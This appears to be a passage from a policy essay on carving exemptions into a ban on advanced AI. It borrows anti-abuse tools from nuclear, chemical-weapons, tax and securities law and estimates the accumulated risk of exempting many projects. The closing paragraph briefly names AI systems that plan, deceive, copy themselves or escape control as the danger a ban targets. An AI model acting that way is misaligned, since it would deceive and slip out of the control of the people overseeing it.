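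The label was plausible at the time because the United States had itself tested nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas. Schneider found no sign that Indian officials had lied about their policy. But American diplomats had told India that nobody could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). In 1972, State Department analysts had predicted that India would defend a test by calling it peaceful. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that, according to an American analyst, India now admits it was testing a weapon design.

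Supplier countries came to rely on more specific promises. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* lists three conditions of supply: the buyer must promise not to use the goods for any explosion, accept international inspections, and impose the same terms on anyone it passes the goods to. A promise not to cause an explosion is easier to verify than a promise of peaceful intent, because seismometers can detect explosions. The suppliers also had to act together. The National Security Archive notes that when Canada stopped providing fuel and equipment after the test, the Soviet Union filled the gap. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed in response to the test, published common guidelines in 1978.

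An exemption for AI safety research would lead to the same dispute, because a model trained to hack for a safety test can hack just as well afterward. The British draft avoids the dispute because, under section 7(3), having another research purpose is not a defense, even if that purpose is genuine. A drafter could instead exempt such work if the model never leaves the test laboratory and inspectors may examine it there, since an official can check both conditions.

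The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, adds a test of quantity. It allows toxic chemicals for "purposes not prohibited", such as industry, medicine and law enforcement, but only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. A plastics factory may hold tons of phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War, because it uses phosgene every day. An army base would have difficulty justifying the same amount. An AI ban could apply this test to compute. A project that claimed to need 10^26 operations to find lung tumors would lose its exemption, because hospitals do the same work with a tiny fraction of that. The regulator would need to know roughly how much compute each kind of work requires, and an honest project with an unusual method might look suspicious.

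Governments still disagreed about what law enforcement included. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl into a Moscow theater where militants were holding about 800 hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. In 2021 the treaty's members adopted the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* through the OPCW, the organization that carries out the treaty. They decided that using such chemicals as aerosols is not consistent with law enforcement, after scientists advised that the margin between an effective dose and a harmful one can be very small in air. The State Department's *Condition 10(C) Report* gives the vote as 85 to 10 and says the American effort on the issue was partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes.

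According to TASS, Russia's envoy objected that the decision didn't specify which chemicals it meant, and that farmers, drug companies and others use about 10,000 such substances. This objection would be serious if the decision banned the chemicals themselves, but it covers only one way of using them for one purpose and leaves the treaty's other permitted purposes alone, as the OPCW (2021) pointed out. A company that makes anesthetics can ignore it. An anti-abuse rule this narrow has few side effects, but it took a long time to adopt and does nothing to stop the next attempt to relabel a prohibited purpose as a permitted one.

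### Substance over form

Tax law has a broader remedy, which is to deny a tax benefit to a transaction that meets a statute's terms but not its purpose. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, it transferred them to a new company, which issued all of its own stock to her, dissolved within days and passed the 1,000 shares on to her. The new company did no other business. She sold the shares at once and claimed the lower tax that applied to a corporate reorganization. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) accepts that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means, but holds that this plan was not the kind of reorganization the statute intended, even though it met the statute's terms.

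Lawyers call this approach substance over form. Some courts upheld a plan that had either a real economic effect or a business purpose, while others required both, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine*. In 2010 Congress wrote the stricter version into the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction now counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. A taxpayer whose transaction fails the test owes a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if they didn't disclose the transaction, even if they acted in good faith.

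Liberty Global tested how this rule applies to splitting. In December 2018 it transferred its stake in a Belgian telecommunications business to its British parent, at a gain of $2.4 billion. Just before the transfer, it rearranged the Belgian companies in three steps that created large earnings on paper. A gap in the 2017 tax law then let it treat the gain as a dividend and deduct all of it. The plan took four days. Liberty Global admitted that the three steps had no real economic effect and no substantial purpose except tax, but argued that steps such as organizing a company were basic business transactions, which Congress had meant to leave alone.

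The Tenth Circuit rejected this argument in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). The court looked at the plan as a whole, regardless of whether each step might be exempt by itself, because otherwise any tax adviser could protect a scheme by building it out of ordinary steps.

A regulator could treat linked AI systems in the same way. One narrow system might write code, another might plan tasks and a third might run experiments. Each could qualify for an exemption, but a program that passed work among them might automate AI research. The regulator would therefore test what they can do together. It couldn't ban all combinations, because many are useful, and Aguirre hopes that developers will combine AI tools into sophisticated systems under human oversight. A hospital with ten exempt systems couldn't test every combination in advance, because there are 1,013 possible groups of two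 or more. A workable rule would require tests only for groups that the hospital uses and that can act without a person's approval.

Securities law deals with splitting more mechanically. Suppose a company advertises shares to accredited investors, who are mostly wealthy people, and in the same week sells the same shares to 30 non-accredited people who saw the advertisement. It calls these sales two private offerings, one under the rule that allows advertising and the other under the rule that allows non-accredited buyers. The SEC can integrate them, which means treating them as a single offering, and that offering breaks both rules because it combines advertising with non-accredited buyers.

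To decide whether a company had split one offering into several, the SEC for decades weighed five factors, including whether the sales were part of one financing plan and happened at about the same time. Companies found the outcome hard to predict. Since 2021, Rule 152 has given them a safe harbor for offerings more than 30 days apart, with some extra conditions where advertising is involved. The rule does not protect any plan to evade registration, even one that technically complies.

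An AI rule should count two training runs together if one uses the other's weights or outputs. A waiting period would not make them separate, because the second run can start from the model that the first produced, however much later it begins. A hospital that trained a tumor model in March and an unrelated model for heart scans in April could count them separately under this rule.

### Counting a parent model's compute

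In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters, yet it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a difficult mathematics competition. Training a small model on a large one's outputs, called distillation, is a common and useful way to make AI cheaper to run. It can also make a small model's own training compute a poor guide to its abilities.

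When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, Aguirre would add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. His total includes every computation whose result could have changed the model's output, traced back through any earlier models. Suppose training the larger model took 5 × 10^25 operations and training its distilled copy took 10^22. Counted alone, the copy's compute is a thousandth of the American bill's threshold for a pause. Under Aguirre's method, it is slightly more than five times the threshold. The same method adds a base model's compute to that of any later fine-tuned version. The count stops where a person has significantly changed the input, and it leaves out discarded trial models.

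This prevents a developer from resetting the count by training a copy, but it could also deny the hospital any exemption based on compute. The hospital's coding agent runs on a large commercial model and chooses settings that affect the tumor model, so the commercial model's compute would probably count toward the tumor model's total. A tumor model that took less than 10^22 operations to train could then exceed 10^25. Chatbots also write a growing share of the text on the internet, so a large model's compute might count toward almost any language model trained on recent web pages. And because AI companies rarely publish their training compute, a small developer often couldn't calculate the total.

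A narrower version would count the parent only if the new model starts from its weights or learns from its open-ended outputs, such as text and code. Simple labels wouldn't count, because they teach the new model much less. If a large model marks a million scans as "tumor" or "no tumor", the labels contain at most a million bits of information, or about 125 kilobytes. The parent's help with the training code wouldn't count either, though any limits on automated research would still apply. The regulator could publish an official figure for each major parent model, so the hospital could look it up.

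### When an exempt system changes

A system can also stop deserving its exemption after it has qualified. Aguirre's definitions account for this by covering what somebody could easily make a system do, and a regulator could define "easily" with numerical limits. For example, testers might have two weeks and 1 percent of the original training compute to turn a passive model into an agent. If they succeeded, the model would not count as passive. A developer could run the same test before release. But the result would become outdated as people found methods that needed less time or compute, and a developer that had published the weights couldn't recall the copies.

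ControlAI's draft for Britain also requires precautions for abilities that nobody planned. These precautions must manage capabilities that aren't precursor skills but are likely to improve one because they depend on similar techniques or knowledge. The clause is sensible as a precaution, but programming skill helps with hacking and conversational skill helps with manipulation, so a strict regulator could use it to restrict most of a general model's useful abilities.

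The draft's emergency directions are better suited to an exempt model that turns out to be dangerous. If a precursor skill reaches or approaches a level that threatens national security, the home secretary can order the developer to stop or change what it is doing, even if it has broken no law. The home secretary must give reasons and consider the effect on lawful work. The order lapses after six months unless the home secretary reviews it and explains the renewal to Parliament. A hospital would have to obey at once, but it wouldn't be accused of a crime. The statute would still need a clause protecting what the hospital had done in good faith before the order.

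Reporting duties help a regulator notice splitting. Under the draft, designated suppliers of computing power would keep a register of their customers and regularly report their capacity and largest users. The home secretary could then see that one company was renting from five suppliers, each aware only of its own share. Every supplier, designated or not, would also have to report a suspicion that a customer was committing an offense.

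Suppliers would report too much, because a supplier can face a civil penalty for failing to report but loses almost nothing by filing an honest report that turns out to be needless. British banks and other businesses have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering, and they send the authorities more than 850,000 reports a year. The draft would require the government to publish guidance on what should raise suspicion. That guidance could list routine medical training as an activity that normally should not.

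Under the draft, suppliers and developers who give false information to conceal something could go to prison for up to two years. That offense covers only the draft's own monitoring and precautions, so a law with exemptions would need a separate offense for claiming them falsely. The law could also revoke an exemption retroactively, as with an advance ruling obtained by a lie. Revocation should require a deliberate falsehood that affected the result. Otherwise, an engineer could face a life sentence because of a wrong date on a form.

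These rules do little about lobbying, because a company that lobbies for a wide exemption and gets it can use it legally. An expiry date gives lawmakers a regular chance to correct an exemption that is too wide. American copyright law, for example, prohibits breaking digital locks, but the Library of Congress grants three-year exemptions, including one for good-faith security research. A group that wants to keep an exemption must ask again, though since 2018 a short request has usually been enough unless someone presents serious evidence against renewal.

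Expiry dates also have drawbacks. A hospital might not start a five-year project under a three-year exemption, and companies with permanent lobbyists can take part in every renewal more easily than a university department can. The statute could let projects that began under an exemption finish under it, within a fixed compute limit. It could also make exemptions for small, narrow systems permanent and set expiry dates only on exemptions for larger or more general systems.

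### Do anti-abuse rules bring the uncertainty back?

Lawmakers create exemptions so that lawyers can tell a board its plans are legally safe. If a court can withdraw an exemption from someone who met its wording, lawyers will again hesitate to say so. The Liberty Global case supports this objection. Judge Allison Eid wrote in dissent that the majority had effectively given the government "a blank check" to challenge transactions it doesn't like. She thought a court must first decide whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant to the kind of transaction at issue. The US Tax Court had reached a similar conclusion in another case in 2025.

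In August the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), with three judges dissenting. The same plan might now succeed or fail depending on where the taxpayer is based. The law firm Davis Polk tells clients to expect the tax authority to have "practical carte blanche" in the Tenth Circuit, and to keep evidence of their business reasons. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) says the decision affects how companies should judge the risk of penalties that apply regardless of fault. A tax litigator quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) expects the authority to use the doctrine more aggressively.

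Defenders of the doctrine answer, as a House committee did in 2010, that no list of rules can cover every future transaction. They can also point out that Liberty Global had little reason to complain of vague law, because it designed its plan around a gap that it knew the government might close, and went through 16 versions. People who search for gaps bear most of the uncertainty, but honest taxpayers bear some too, because they can't be sure how an official will see an unusual plan.

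The objection applies much more to some anti-abuse rules than to others. Aguirre's compute accounting is complicated, but a developer with the right figures can work out whether a project qualifies before starting it. The same is true of an expiry date or a two-week modification test. Only an open-ended standard, such as one that denies protection to any project contrary to the purpose of the ban, leaves a developer guessing how a judge will rule.

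Whether people will accept the small risk that an open-ended standard adds also depends on the penalty. A firm that can only be fined may accept it, but a director facing prison might not. Substance over form has worked tolerably in tax largely because taxpayers who lose usually only owe money.

A ban could therefore treat losing the exemption separately from committing a crime. If the regulator found an abuse, the developer would have to stop, and its protection would end on the day it received notice. Prosecuting it for earlier work would require proof that it had intended to defeat the ban. The hospital would then risk an interrupted project, while a company that had deliberately divided up a prohibited training run would still risk prison.

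British tax law shows how to narrow an anti-abuse standard. Since 2013, a general rule has let the tax authority cancel the benefit of an abusive arrangement, but only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. The authority must first ask an independent panel for an opinion. Some clever schemes probably escape this test. Under an AI ban, lawmakers could accept that some small projects would escape in this way, since those projects would face only rules with definite answers, and apply a stricter standard to large projects.

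### The argument from unequal stakes

Some supporters of a ban would reject even that compromise, because the two kinds of mistake are so unequal. A wrongly refused exemption might cost some patients an early diagnosis. A wrongly granted one might, in the worst case, cost everyone their lives. Suppose lawmakers exempt 10,000 projects, and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of hiding a catastrophic one. The chance that at least one of them is catastrophic is

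1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 percent

These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a risk that looks negligible for one project can add up over thousands.

If screening catches nine dangerous projects in ten, the chance that each exempted project hides a catastrophe falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and the total risk falls to about 1 percent. A compute floor, below which a project is too small to be catastrophic, reduces the number of projects that could cause a catastrophe. If only 100 of the 10,000 projects are above the floor and each still has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the total risk is about 0.1 percent.

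That last step may not hold. If 1 in 100,000 was an average over all 10,000 projects, the 100 large ones must have carried the whole risk, at about 1 in 1,000 each, and the total is still 9.5 percent. The floor then doesn't reduce the risk, but it shows which projects carry it. Lawmakers could examine each of the 100 large projects instead of exempting them, and leave the other 9,900 exempt. But one discovery could make many small projects dangerous at the same time, so their risks aren't independent.

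Part of the 9.5 percent would exist even without exemptions, since someone willing to hide a catastrophic project might break the law anyway. The fair comparison is between the risk with exemptions and the risk without them.

Even so, the argument remains strong if the stakes are human extinction. Suppose the 10,000 projects are worth £4 million each, or £40 billion. If we value each of 8 billion lives at £1 million, extinction would cost £8,000 trillion. The exemptions would be worthwhile only if they raised the chance of extinction by less than 1 in 200,000, or 1 in 2 billion per project. Experience can't show that a risk is so low. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, most of them small, and none has caused a catastrophe. By a standard statistical rule, that record makes a risk above about 1.5 in a million per model unlikely, but can't rule out a much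 smaller one.

Supporters of exemptions therefore have to argue from how the systems work. A small model trained only on scans has no evident way to learn to plan, deceive or copy itself, whatever its owner intends. Supporters can also reply that if the argument needs no evidence of danger, it also applies to ordinary computer programs and university mathematics courses. Nobody can show that either has less than a 1 in 2 billion chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and few people would ban them. The argument is strongest against exempting large, general systems, because researchers can describe how one might escape control.
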